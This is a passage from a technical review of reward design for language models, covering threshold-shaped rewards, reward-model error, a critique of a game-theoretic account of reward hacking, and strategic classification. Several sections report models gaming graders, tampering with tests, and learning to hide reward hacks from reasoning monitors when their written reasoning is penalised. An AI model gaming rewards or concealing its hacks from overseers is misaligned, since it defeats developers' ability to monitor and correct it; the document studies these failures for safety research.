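This approach is much cheaper than the method in *PARL*, which needs second derivatives of the policy's objective. The closed-form response makes those unnecessary.

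### What the maximum reward controls

The maximum $B$ limits how far the policy can drift from the base model. The base model's own value of $J$ is its average reward, which is at least 0. A policy that does at least as well must have $\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\ge0$, and its average reward is at most $B$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le B/\beta.$$

For methods that apply the reward at every token (a word or piece of a word), Wang and colleagues prove a weaker limit of $TB/\beta$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. With $B=15$, $\beta=2$ and 128 tokens, the limit is 960, which is too loose to be very useful.

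Experiments give better evidence that bounding the reward helps. Wang and colleagues increased the strength of the reward, $1/\beta$, for a model whose token rewards had no upper limit. Its reward rose, but GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as the base model's less than 40% of the time. This did not happen when they capped each token's reward at 2.

The theorem doesn't determine $B$, and the choice of $B$ can change which answers earn a reward. If the overseer in the three-answer example raises $B$ from 3 to 5, the threshold rises from 0.93 to 1.32. The decent answer now earns nothing, and the policy gives the excellent answer 60% of the time.

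### Experiments with shaped rewards

Wang and colleagues tested their method without retraining any model, using two existing techniques that adjust a model's token probabilities as it generates text. ARGS scores the most likely next tokens with a reward model. Controlled decoding uses a separate network that predicts the reward of the finished answer.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with prompts from two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. Published reward models served as a proxy for the user's utility. The main baselines were the unshaped reward and "Minmax", which rescales each prompt's rewards to range from 0 to a set maximum. The table gives average rewards.

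| Model, prompts and method | Base model | Unshaped | Minmax | Threshold-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |

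The shaped reward came first every time, usually by a modest margin. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding with Llama because it did not improve on the base model even with the unshaped reward.

These figures come from the same reward model that was used to guide the writing, so an independent judge is important. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts in each setting and rated the shaped method's answers as better or equal 66.8% of the time against the unshaped reward, 69.6% against Minmax, and 66.7% against a third baseline that standardises rewards by their mean and standard deviation. These win-tie rates count ties as successes, so two equally good methods would both score above 50%.

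The experiments test the theorem only loosely. Wang and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve,

$$r(a)=\frac{B}{1+\exp\bigl(-\alpha\,(u(a)-m^*)\bigr)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the steepness, because tiny differences near a sharp threshold can flip an answer's reward from 0 to $B$. They also chose the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling. When solving for the threshold, they capped the factor $e^{B/\beta}$ at 2, although $B=10$ and $\beta=2$ would give 148. This puts the threshold closer to the base model's average than the theorem would. Even so, the position of the threshold seems to matter. With Qwen on SHP, centring the curve on the plain average lowered the reward from 3.40 to 3.30 under ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18 under controlled decoding.

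### When the overseer's estimate of utility is wrong

The theorem assumes that the leader knows $u$. An overseer really has an estimate, $\hat u=u+e$, and the policy's response to that estimate is

$$\pi(a\mid q)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{u(a)/\beta}\,e^{e(a)/\beta}.$$

The error in the reward multiplies an answer's probability just as real utility does. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar extra factor for rewards that partly track a spurious feature. It also constructs a two-answer case where training makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

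Shaping can amplify such an error. Suppose the user in the political example actually values the common, left-leaning answer at 2 and the neutral one at 1, but the overseer has swapped the two values. The base model's expected utility is 1.90. Training on the mistaken utilities lowers it to 1.77, and training on the shaped rewards of 0 and 3 lowers it to 1.31. The threshold reward is still the best one for the estimated utility, but it is no longer guaranteed to help the user.

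Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, also observe that optimisation favours answers the preference model overvalues, so the model's errors don't average out. They use a second leader-follower game to find such answers. One language model writes an answer, and another writes a rival answer that makes several preference models disagree as much as possible about the pair. People can then label this difficult pair. In tests, this produced more pairs on which the preference models both disagreed strongly and, on average, ranked the answers the wrong way round. The method will miss any error that all the preference models share.

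Overseers can't detect the problem from the training reward alone. In a legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the training reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The training reward was based on surface features, so this is a case where the estimate of the true reward was very poor.

The damage also depends on how extreme the errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not vanishingly rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no gain in utility. Suppose the base model gives a worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores it at a million. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 10,000 in average reward, with a divergence of about 0.08.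 If no reward can exceed 3, the same policy gains at most 0.03, which is less than the KL penalty when $\beta$ is 1.

A maximum reward is therefore more useful when the estimate is unreliable, because it stops one absurd score from dominating, but it doesn't correct the ranking. As $B/\beta$ grows, the threshold approaches the highest estimated utility, and answers may exceed it mainly because of errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that selecting answers above a very high cut-off gains nothing over the base model if the errors are independent of utility and much heavier-tailed. If errors and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise utility without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors are independent of utility.

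How much drift an estimate can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They show that the gain over the base model is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further drift adds risk without raising this limit. Combined with the earlier bound on drift, this suggests keeping $B/\beta$ to roughly $\log(pM)$.

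Aouad and colleagues tested how the law depends on data. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's judgements as correct and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. In their main test, the best achievable gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain, but under both the gain grows slowly as data is added. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train policies, so the suggested limit on $B/\beta$ remains an extrapolation.

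Wang and colleagues tested how well their gains hold up when the reward contains errors. When they added independent random noise to the reward, the shaped method still beat the unshaped one, by 3.31 to 3.14 in one comparison and 3.40 to 3.31 in the other. This is a mild test, because real reward models tend to make systematic mistakes. In a harder test, they used one reward model to guide the writing and another to grade the answers. The shaped method still scored highest in all three pairings. Its smallest gain over the unshaped reward was 0.06, for two reward models that disagreed on 40% of answer pairs.

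An overseer with some reliable judgements can use them to choose how hard to optimise. Khalaf and colleagues show that for a broad class of methods that select among sampled answers, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. If the true reward rises and then falls, the overseer can search for the peak using answers that have both true and estimated scores.

### When the policy falls short of its best response

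A language model writes one token at a time, so sampling from the exact best response would require summing over every possible continuation at each step. Khalaf and colleagues note that this is computationally prohibitive, so any real follower only approximates the best response. The threshold is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but the limit $B/\beta$ on drift still holds as long as the policy does at least as well as the base model on $J$.

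Gradient training changes a policy according to differences in reward among the answers it samples. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward has low variance across the initial policy's answers. The minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount scales as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, if it gives all the likely answers nearly the same score.

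They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. One of the rewards ranked answers perfectly but compressed the differences between their scores. It raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models, the best of which ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and could start to fall.

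The true utility therefore still need not be the best reward, but the reason is now that a policy needs a signal it can learn from. The best signal depends on the starting policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same set of published reward models, different reward models worked best for different language models.

This counts against a high threshold. In the three-answer example with $B=5$, the theorem's reward goes only to the excellent answer, which the base model gives once in 100 attempts. An exact best response to this reward would achieve an expected utility of 1.32. Also rewarding the decent answer would lower that to 1.02, but make the reward's variance under the base model 21 times as high. In a short training run, the second reward could well produce the better policy.

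With a threshold reward, the exact best response also preserves variety among good answers, but an approximate follower may lose it. Every answer above the threshold gets the same reward, so the exact best response keeps those answers in the same proportions as the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a similar case, with all-or-nothing rewards and a KL penalty, on policies too simple to represent the target distribution. Across eight random base models, the share of valid outputs approached 100%, but the policies' variety fell towards zero. They ended up further from the target than other policies of the same simple type.

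## Reward hacking as a best response to incomplete measurement

The overseer in the previous section tried to score everything it cared about, even if it made errors, but many rewards leave something out. A test suite checks whether a program runs correctly but not whether another programmer could read it, so training on test results may produce working code that nobody can maintain. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the overseer wanted. In leader-follower terms, the follower has behaved as expected by giving its best response to a reward that omits part of the leader's payoff.

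### Paying for part of a job

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their answer is that most jobs combine several tasks, some much harder to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend more time on tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity.

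An hour spent on one task can't be spent on another, so a stronger incentive for the measured task means the worker gives up more pay for each hour spent on the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to offer no bonus and rely on the worker's own sense of what the job requires.

That advice only makes sense if people do some useful work without a bonus. Language models have a rough counterpart in the tendencies they get from pretraining and fine-tuning, which may favour good answers before reinforcement learning begins.

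### Axioms and effective weights

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the argument over to AI training. They start from five axioms, which they intend to be impossible for an alignment researcher to deny:

1. The quality of an output has $N\ge2$ separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them, with $K<N$.
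3. The policy's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The policy has a limited budget $B$ of effort to divide among the qualities.
5. With $T$ tools that can be combined, the number of qualities is at least $T+\alpha T(T-1)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact.

The overseer's payoff is $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $w_i$ is the value it places on quality $i$. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $q_i=g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns.

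None of this determines how a policy divides its effort, so Wang and Huang add an assumption that does much of the work. The policy behaves as if it were solving

$$\max_{e}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde w_i\,g_i(e_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i e_i\le B,\qquad \tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if quality } i \text{ is measured}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it isn't.}\end{cases}$$

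Here $r_i>0$ is the reward's weight on quality $i$, and $\tilde w_i$ is the effective weight. The "alignment gap", $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is near 0, the policy weighs the qualities almost as the overseer does, and when it is near 1, the policy responds almost entirely to the reward. The formula can describe the policy's behaviour even if the policy doesn't calculate any of these quantities. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

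### Why unmeasured qualities get too little

The main proposition is that the policy never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the overseer would want, and puts in strictly less if both the ideal allocation and the policy's own give every quality some effort.

At the policy's optimum, moving a little effort from one quality to another gains nothing, so $\tilde w_i g_i'(e_i)$ must equal the same number $\mu$ for every quality. In the overseer's ideal allocation, $w_i g_i'(\bar e_i)$ must likewise equal some number $\bar\mu$. Dividing the first condition by the second gives

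$$\frac{g_i'(e_i)}{g_i'(\bar e_i)}=\frac{\mu/\bar\mu}{D_i},\qquad D_i=\frac{\tilde w_i}{w_i}.$$

Because returns diminish, a quality gets more than its ideal effort when $D_i$ is above $\mu/\bar\mu$ and less when it is below. The two allocations use the same total effort, so if one quality gets more than its ideal effort, another must get less. The unmeasured qualities all have the lowest ratio, $D_i=1-\lambda$, so they are the ones certain to get less than their ideal effort.

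Suppose an overseer values correctness and readability equally, with $w_1=w_2=1$. Each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the effort budget is 1, and $\lambda=0.5$. The reward measures only correctness, with weight 1. The effective weights are then 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. With square-root returns, the AI divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, spending 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on readability. The overseer's payoff is $\sqrt{0.8}+\sqrt{0.2}=1.342$, compared with 1.414 for an even split.

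That is a loss of about 5%, from a policy that largely ignores half of what it should optimize. A larger budget would improve both qualities without changing the proportions. "Too little effort" here means less than the overseer would choose, so readability could improve throughout training and still count as neglected.

### An error in the corollary

Wang and Huang call $D_i$ a distortion index and propose that developers calculate it before deployment to predict which qualities a policy will overdo and which it will neglect. They state in Corollary 1(c) that a measured quality gets less than its ideal effort if the reward underweights it ($r_i<w_i$ and $D_i<1$).

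The example contradicts this. If the overseer lowers the weight on correctness from 1 to 0.9, its effective weight falls to 0.95 and its share of effort is

$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2+0.5^2}\approx0.78,$$

which is still far more than the ideal 0.5. The corollary compares $D_i$ with 1, when the proper comparison is with $\mu/\bar\mu$. In this case $D_1$ is 0.95 and $\mu/\bar\mu$ is about 0.76. Effort is limited, so what matters is how strongly the reward favours a quality relative to the others, and readability has an index of only 0.5.

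Part (b), the opposite claim that a measured quality with $r_i>w_i$ gets more than its ideal effort, fails for the same reason. Suppose there are three equally valued qualities, two of them measured with weights of 1.2 and 3, and $\lambda$ is again 0.5. The indices are then 1.1, 2 and 0.5. The first quality gets 22% of the effort, less than its ideal share of 33%, even though the reward overweights it.

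The main proposition remains true, and the index is still partly useful. As long as every quality gets some effort, the one with the highest index gets too much and the one with the lowest gets too little. One of Wang and Huang's applications is sycophancy, where raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing falsehood, so the reward favours user satisfaction over accuracy. With only those two qualities, the prediction of too much flattery still holds. To tell whether a quality in the middle of the ranking gets too much or too little effort, a developer would have to solve for the whole allocation.

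### The weight the leader would choose

The corollary's error matters most to an overseer trying to correct the imbalance. Continuing to lower the weight on correctness gives these results:

| Weight on correctness | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.351 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.387 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.413 |
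| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |

The best weight in this example is zero, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. Wang and Huang rule it out by requiring a positive weight on every measured quality, and the leader in their model never chooses the weights. The "equilibrium" in their title is therefore only the follower's part of a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best response to given weights. A leader who anticipated that response and could set the weight to zero would remove the distortion.

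Nobody trains a model this way, because developers use reinforcement learning to make models more capable, and a model that gets no reward for working code may never learn to write it. The formula leaves this out because it treats the budget and the alignment gap as fixed, so the reward can only redirect effort that the policy would have made anyway. A full account would weigh what the policy learns from a partial reward against what the reward distorts, but the proposition covers only the distortion.

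### Omission matters only where qualities compete

The fixed budget also forces a trade-off between measured and unmeasured qualities. KL-penalised training has no such budget. It shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, which doesn't necessarily harm qualities the reward ignores.

Suppose a reference model's programs pass the tests half the time and are readable half the time, and the two are independent. If a pass earns one point more than a failure and $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the odds of passing by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The pass rate rises to 88%, while the share of readable programs stays at 50%.

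Now suppose passing and readability conflict, so that only 20% of passing programs are readable but 80% of failing ones are. The same training lowers the share of readable programs from 50% to 27%. If readable programs were more likely to pass, training would raise that share without measuring readability.

Leaving something out of a reward therefore produces reward hacking only if high-scoring answers also tend to be worse in the respect left out. Wang and Huang acknowledge that qualities can be correlated, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They argue that correlation weakens the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones. That conclusion depends on the budget, because the independent case above has no distortion.

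Diverting effort is also a mild kind of hacking. In this model the evaluation measures correctness perfectly, and the policy earns its score by producing correct work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score. A flawed checker can fail to distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, training will favour it. The paper sorts reward hacking into four levels: exaggerating surface features such as length, taking shortcuts such as invented reasoning, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests or logs. Wang and Huang's proposition fits the first level best. It describes a policy that neglects readability in favour of correctness, whereas a policy that rewrites a failing test delivers neither.

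### A gap that may not stay fixed

In the leader-follower model, the alignment gap is a single number, the same for every quality and situation, but there are reasons to doubt that real policies have one. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that how often the AI games a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight and its grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same dependence in the o3 checkpoints they tested, and it was stronger after further training. A gap measured in one setting could therefore be a poor guide to the gap in another, and the training that the leader-follower model is meant to describe may itself widen the gap.

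The influence of beliefs undermines the particular formula but still fits the general idea of a best response, since the behavior that earns the most reward depends on who is checking.

Not every hack is a best response. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes a model that learned to hack even though its training labels were perfect. In an analysis of the reasoning traces in the training data, half mentioned a test case and about a third included a stated intention to pass the tests. The model may have learned a way of thinking about tests from examples whose results were all acceptable. An overseer who attributed every hack to a gap in the reward would misdiagnose this one.

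### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. An overseer has to check that the agent uses each tool properly and combines tools properly, such as by passing a search result to a calculator in the right units. The number of tool pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers approaches zero as tools are added.

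If every pair of tools interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 qualities to check, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. An overseer that can check two qualities per tool covers at most 36% of them for the first agent and 4% for the second.

The arithmetic is right, but the quadratic growth is an axiom. Wang and Huang defend it by pointing out that tools which never interact would be pointless to combine, but this rules out only the case of no interactions at all. If each tool interacted with five others, the number of qualities would be 3.5 per tool, and the overseer could keep covering 57% of them however many tools were added. Software engineers work hard to keep components independent, largely so that the number of interactions to check stays manageable. Nobody seems to have measured how the number of interactions grows as an agent gains tools.

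Another objection is that one end-to-end check can cover many interactions at once. If an overseer checks whether a travel agent's customer ends up with a valid ticket, a mistake in almost any combination of tools will affect the result. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one dimension, however complicated the evaluator. But the overseer's own payoff, $\sum_i w_i q_i$, is also a single number, and a policy rewarded with exactly that number would produce the ideal allocation. The number of scores matters less than which qualities affect them and how strongly. A single score may still be hard to learn from or depend on the wrong qualities.

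Even if coverage does fall towards zero, the loss need not grow. Wang and Huang's first proposition shows only that some distortion exists, but they cite it as showing that distortion rises as coverage falls, and conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound. The table below extends the square-root example to a large number of equally valued qualities, with $\lambda=0.5$, and gives the overseer's payoff as a share of the ideal.

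| Share of qualities measured | Each measured quality keeps weight 1 | Total reward weight stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 96% | 55% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 20% |

In the middle column, the loss peaks when the overseer measures a third of the qualities, then shrinks as the measured share falls further. When the overseer measures almost none of the qualities, the unmeasured ones compete mainly with one another, on equal terms. In the right-hand column, the overseer concentrates the same total reward on fewer and fewer qualities, and the loss grows towards 100%. The second proposition doesn't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't specify how the weights change as the number of tools grows.

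The right-hand column looks closer to the usual worry about agents, in which everything depends on a single test of success, but its results depend on an extra assumption about rewards. A larger alignment gap would also greatly reduce the payoff in the middle column. With $\lambda=0.9$ and 10% of qualities measured, that payoff falls to 58% of the ideal.

Wang and Huang propose a direct test in which the same base model gets larger and larger sets of tools and is measured on qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They report no experiments of their own. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which suggests that hacking is not simply increasing. Wang and Huang's model can explain this if developers have narrowed the alignment gap or improved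 their evaluations, but then the number of tools alone poorly predicts how much a system will hack.

### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will go beyond responding to a fixed evaluation and spend some of its effort making its outputs harder to evaluate. Below a threshold of capability, it puts all its effort into the task. Above the threshold, returns on ordinary work have diminished so much that it gains more by interfering with the evaluation, and making the agent more capable could then leave the overseer worse off.

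They acknowledge that they haven't proved this. They assume that the evaluation's effective coverage never improves as the agent becomes more capable, and they haven't verified that the net benefit of interference changes in the way the threshold requires.

A more basic difficulty is that, under the payoff in the first proposition, interference can only hurt the policy, because a quality that drops out of the evaluation stops earning reward. In the example with correctness and readability, the policy's best attainable payoff is 1.118 while the overseer measures correctness and 0.707 once it doesn't. For interference to help the policy, a degraded evaluator has to keep awarding points that the policy no longer earns, as a checker does when it can't recognise a fabricated proof. The conjecture may well be true of evaluators like that, but it needs a different model of the reward.

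The assumption about coverage has some support. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models before release and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This trend across models doesn't show that any of them spends effort on evading its evaluators. Outputs may become harder to check simply because they are longer and more complicated.

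### A penalty on written reasoning

An accident at Google made an evaluation less reliable during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's own account, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

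Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. It reports that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions during training. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly level. That comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

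The percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined exactly. If hacks became 26% more common, as the features associated with them did, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The large fall in hacking-related terms therefore probably overstates the decline in open hacking.

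Suppose a hack earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty for discussing a hack is 0.5. Hacking openly then earns 0.5, so an honest attempt would be the better choice if those were the only options. But a hack that the model doesn't mention still earns 1, because the penalty applies only to what the model writes about the hack. A best-response argument therefore predicts that training will move the policy towards silent hacking.

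Wang and Huang's formula is less helpful here. If we treat reasoning that doesn't mention hacking as a measured quality and honest work as an unmeasured one, the formula predicts that the first will draw effort away from the second. But leaving out a sentence takes hardly any effort, and the two qualities aren't separate, since the penalty applies only when there is a hack to discuss. The formula also doesn't predict how quickly the model will stop mentioning its hacks. By the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of them, so it was some way from a full best response. The rise in hacking may have had nothing to do with the penalty, because the published comparison with the other run covers only what the model wrote.

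OpenAI researchers had seen the same pattern earlier. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that monitoring a model's reasoning could catch hacks far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. When the researchers put enough training pressure on that reasoning, models learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. Developers can easily apply such pressure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

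Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for the fixed wage, since the overseer deliberately attaches no incentive to something it can observe. But the overseer then can't use the reasoning to train the hacking away directly, and has to find the same hacks again in the model's actions or with a better test.

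## Which side leads depends on how fast each adapts

So far, the overseer has set a reward once and the policy has responded. Over months, though, developers repair a test that a model has learned to game, the model trains against the repaired test, and the developers look for the next hack. Because each side responds to the other, it isn't obvious which one to call the leader.

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the slower side leads, because the faster side adjusts to each of the slower side's moves before the next one. Strategic classification is the study of models that classify people who can change the data the model uses, as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work treated the decision-maker as the leader and assumed that people respond to a new model immediately.

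### Speed and the order of play

Suppose a company leaves a spam filter in place for many months. Spammers do best to write whatever gets past that filter. The company is the leader because it can choose the filter knowing that they will do this.

Now suppose the company retrains its filter every couple of hours, while spammers revise their emails once a week. Writing an email to beat the current filter achieves little, because the filter will change within hours. The week's clicks depend on the filter the company trains in response. Spammers should therefore choose the email that does best after the company has reacted to it. This makes them the leader and the faster-adapting company the follower.

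In the general model, $\theta$ is the decision-maker's model, $\mu$ summarises the behaviour of the people it judges (the agents), and $L(\mu,\theta)$ and $R(\mu,\theta)$ are the losses of the decision-maker and the agents. Time is divided into epochs. In each one, the slower side updates once and the faster side then updates $\tau$ times. Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker proactive if it is slower than the agents and reactive if it is faster. When $\tau$ is large, the faster side gets close to its best response within each epoch, so the slower side's loss is approximately

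$$\text{proactive: } L\bigl(\mu^*(\theta),\theta\bigr)\qquad\qquad\text{reactive: } R\bigl(\mu,\theta^*(\mu)\bigr),$$

where the star marks a best response.

A proactive decision-maker can minimise its loss without knowing what the agents want. It shifts its model slightly in a random direction, waits for the agents to adapt, and uses the resulting loss to estimate which way to move. Zrnic and colleagues prove that its average loss approaches the Stackelberg value if the agents are no-regret learners, meaning that their average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. They also assume that losses are bounded and change smoothly, and that the leader's loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. With $d$ parameters and $T$ epochs, the average excess loss shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt d/T^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs.

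This bound assumes that $\tau$ grows without limit, but a fixed speed advantage can be enough. If the agents use gradient descent on a well-behaved problem whose steepest curvature is about 10 times its shallowest, and take half the largest permitted step, 45 updates per epoch preserve the same rate. The agents must start each epoch where they left off, because if they started afresh, the error from their incomplete adaptation would recur in every epoch.

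The theorem for a reactive decision-maker requires the decision-maker's updates to converge to a best response within each epoch. The agents must be no-regret learners when their losses are measured after the decision-maker reacts, and their choices must depend continuously on past play. Both sides' average losses then approach those of the equilibrium in which the agents lead.

### Why a decision-maker may prefer to follow

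A one-dimensional version of an example in Zrnic and colleagues shows why the order matters. Each person has a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome equal to that feature plus noise. The decision-maker predicts the outcome by multiplying the feature by a weight $\theta$. People want high predictions and can inflate their feature by any amount $\mu$ up to 2, which raises their prediction by $\mu\theta$. Leaving out the noise, the decision-maker's loss is

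$$\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2+\tfrac12(\mu\theta)^2.$$

| | Inflation $\mu$ | Weight $\theta$ | Agents' gain | Decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agents lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker leads, agents inflate the feature by the full 2 however small its positive weight, so the decision-maker does best to nearly ignore it. When the agents lead, they know that the decision-maker will respond to inflation of $\mu$ by setting $\theta=1/(1+\mu^2)$. Their gain is then $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, which is largest at $\mu=1$. They therefore inflate by only 1 so that the feature keeps some influence, and both sides are better off than when the decision-maker leads.

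This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that a leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. An inflation of 2 and a weight of 0.2 are best responses to each other, so the decision-maker gets its Nash payoff by leading. It gets no more than that because no positive weight makes the agents inflate less. It would benefit if they did, but only they can commit to inflating less.

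Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In their version, only people whose true label is negative manipulate their features, as spammers do. Neither side does worse when the agents lead, whatever the original data.

The first simulation used 100 data points and ran for 50,000 epochs, with the faster side making 200 updates per epoch. With a manipulation limit of 2, both sides had lower losses when the agents led if 10% or 50% of cases were positive. The order made no difference in the long run when 90% were positive, or when the limit was 1. A second simulation replaced the limit with a cost of manipulation and used 100 updates per epoch. Both sides again preferred the agents to lead when this cost was low. The difference disappeared when the cost was 20 times as high and 90% of cases were positive.

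These are tiny problems, with one or two features. In every run, the slower side used the trial-and-error method described above, which, unlike an ordinary gradient learner, measures losses after the other side has reacted.

### The leader's position and the leader's foresight

Suppose the agents in the one-dimensional example adapt slowly, but treat the current weight as fixed whenever they update. The true effect of a little more inflation on their gain is

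$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\bigl[\mu\,\theta^*(\mu)\bigr]=\underbrace{\frac{1}{1+\mu^2}}_{\text{at the current weight}}-\underbrace{\frac{2\mu^2}{(1+\mu^2)^2}}_{\text{change in the weight}}.$$

Agents who ignore the change in the weight respond only to the first term, which is always positive. They pass the best point at $\mu=1$ and continue to 2, where they gain 0.40 instead of 0.50. The decision-maker's loss also rises to 0.40. These agents are in the leader's position because they adapt slowly, but they end up at the Nash equilibrium because they don't anticipate how the weight will change. When the slow side is a policy and the fast side is its evaluator, the term the policy ignores is the steering term.

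A lemma in Zrnic and colleagues' paper makes the same distinction. When the decision-maker is fast enough, the agents' total loss is what a Stackelberg leader would incur by taking the same actions, whether or not the agents behave rationally. Speed therefore determines the loss that results from the slower side's choices but not whether that side chooses well, so the convergence theorem has to assume separately that it does.

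A side can have foresight without a theory of how the other side works. Spammers could get enough of it by trying different degrees of disguise and keeping whichever earned the most clicks over a whole week, because that count would include clicks after the filter had reacted. Zrnic and colleagues also cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who occasionally logged off together, waited for the apparent shortage to raise fares, and then came back.

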